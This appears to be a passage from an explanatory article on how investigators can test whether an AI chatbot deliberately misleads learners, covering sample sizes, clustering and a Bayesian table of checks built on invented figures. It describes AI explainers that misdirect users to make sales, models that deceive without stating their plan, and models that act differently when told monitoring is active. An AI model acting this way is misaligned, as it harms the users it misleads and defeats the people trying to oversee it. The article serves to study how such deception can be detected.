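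New wording may also change something other than the incentive. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. It more likely refused because the extra sentence drew attention to the danger than because he no longer needed the information. Yet their test, applied mechanically, implies from the refusal that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The investigator can reduce this problem by mentioning the shop's earnings in every prompt and changing only which machine earns more.

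Finding no change does not clear the explainer either, because it may have had two reasons to mislead, such as making a sale and pleasing customers who already own the shop's brand, and removing one may leave the other. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) varied whether prompts told models that monitoring was active, and they likewise warn that finding no difference does not rule out a hidden aim.

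Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can provide more direct evidence. Smith and colleagues think a clearly stated intent to deceive is generally enough to label a case as deceptive. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of honest failure, because a model might deceive without writing out its plan.

### How many answers the study needs

With 200 independent answers in each group, a fall from 60 to 50 per cent is only just significant at the usual .05 level:

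z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.0

Here z is the difference divided by its standard error, and 0.55 is the average accuracy of the two groups. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4 times in 100.

A clinician who compares a score with chance needs fewer answers than an investigator who must estimate the baseline from a second group, because the error in that estimate adds to the error in the other group's score. If the investigator knew that the true baseline was 60 per cent, the same 200 answers after the explanation would give a z of 2.9, and about 97 would give a z of 2.0, compared with 400 in the two groups together.

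Smaller losses take far more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 55 per cent at the .05 level, each group needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

answers. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Even for a true fall of 10 points, each group needs about 385 answers. With 200, she would miss it about half the time.

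These figures assume independent answers, so the investigator has to group the answers by explanation and allow for the mistakes that readers of the same one share. If m learners read each explanation, and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the number of answers is worth only as much as that number divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

independent ones. Suppose the 200 answers come from 10 explanations with 20 readers each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 2.9, so they are worth about 69 independent answers. If the baseline answers clustered to the same degree, z would fall from 2.0 to 1.2.

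Recruiting more readers helps only up to a point. With 10 explanations and this correlation, a million readers would provide no more information than 100 independent answers. She would need about 220 explanations, with 20 readers each, to detect the 5-point fall. Using the same items in every group helps, because their difficulty then affects every group equally, but the explanations will still vary.

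The investigator also has to compare the suspect chatbot directly with the honest explainer. Suppose learners score 60 per cent in the baseline group, 50 with the chatbot and 52 with the honest explainer, with 200 independent answers per group. Only the chatbot's loss against the baseline is statistically significant (z is 2.0 for the chatbot and 1.6 for the honest explainer), but the 2-point difference between the explainers could easily be due to chance.

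Requiring several comparisons to succeed makes misdirection easier to miss. If each of four independent comparisons has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, all four will do so only 41 per cent of the time.

### From a suspicious score to a probability

Even a real loss says little about intent if honest explainers often cause one. The following figures are invented. Imagine that 5 per cent of explainers are misdirecting their learners, and that a significant loss appears in 30 per cent of those cases and 10 per cent of honest ones. The probability of misdirection after seeing such a loss is

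(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.015 / 0.110 ≈ 14 per cent

Out of 1,000 explainers, 50 are misdirecting, and 15 of those leave learners worse off than no explanation would. Of the 950 honest explainers, 95 do the same. This loss is three times as common among misdirecting explainers, but honest explainers still account for most of the cases because there are so many more of them.

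The table applies the controls one after another to these 110 cases. The numbers that pass each check are also invented.

| Cases that remain after each check | Misdirecting | Honest | Probability of misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners fall below the baseline | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| The explainer answers the items correctly itself | 14 | 50 | 22% |
| Filler text does not cause the loss | 14 | 45 | 24% |
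| An equally able honest explainer does not cause it | 13 | 20 | 39% |
| Several kinds of learner lose | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Errors gather on the wrong option the explanation supports | 11 | 6 | 65% |
| The explanation improves when misleading no longer pays | 8 | 1 | 89% |

A check raises the probability of misdirection only if it rules out a larger share of the honest cases than of the misdirecting ones. The filler-text check adds little here because few of the honest explainers did harm only by distracting people. It might matter more in a study with very long explanations.

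If three honest cases passed every check instead of one, the final probability would fall from 89 to 73 per cent. Nobody has measured how often honest AI explainers would pass these checks, so an investigator can't yet reliably estimate this probability for a real case.

The conclusion also depends on the initial probability. If she had good reason to set it at 30 per cent, perhaps because the shop had misled customers before, the loss alone would raise it to 56 per cent.

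The checks also miss most of the misdirecting explainers. In this example, only 8 of the 50 meet all the criteria for misdirection, and 35 of the other 42 never produced a significant loss.
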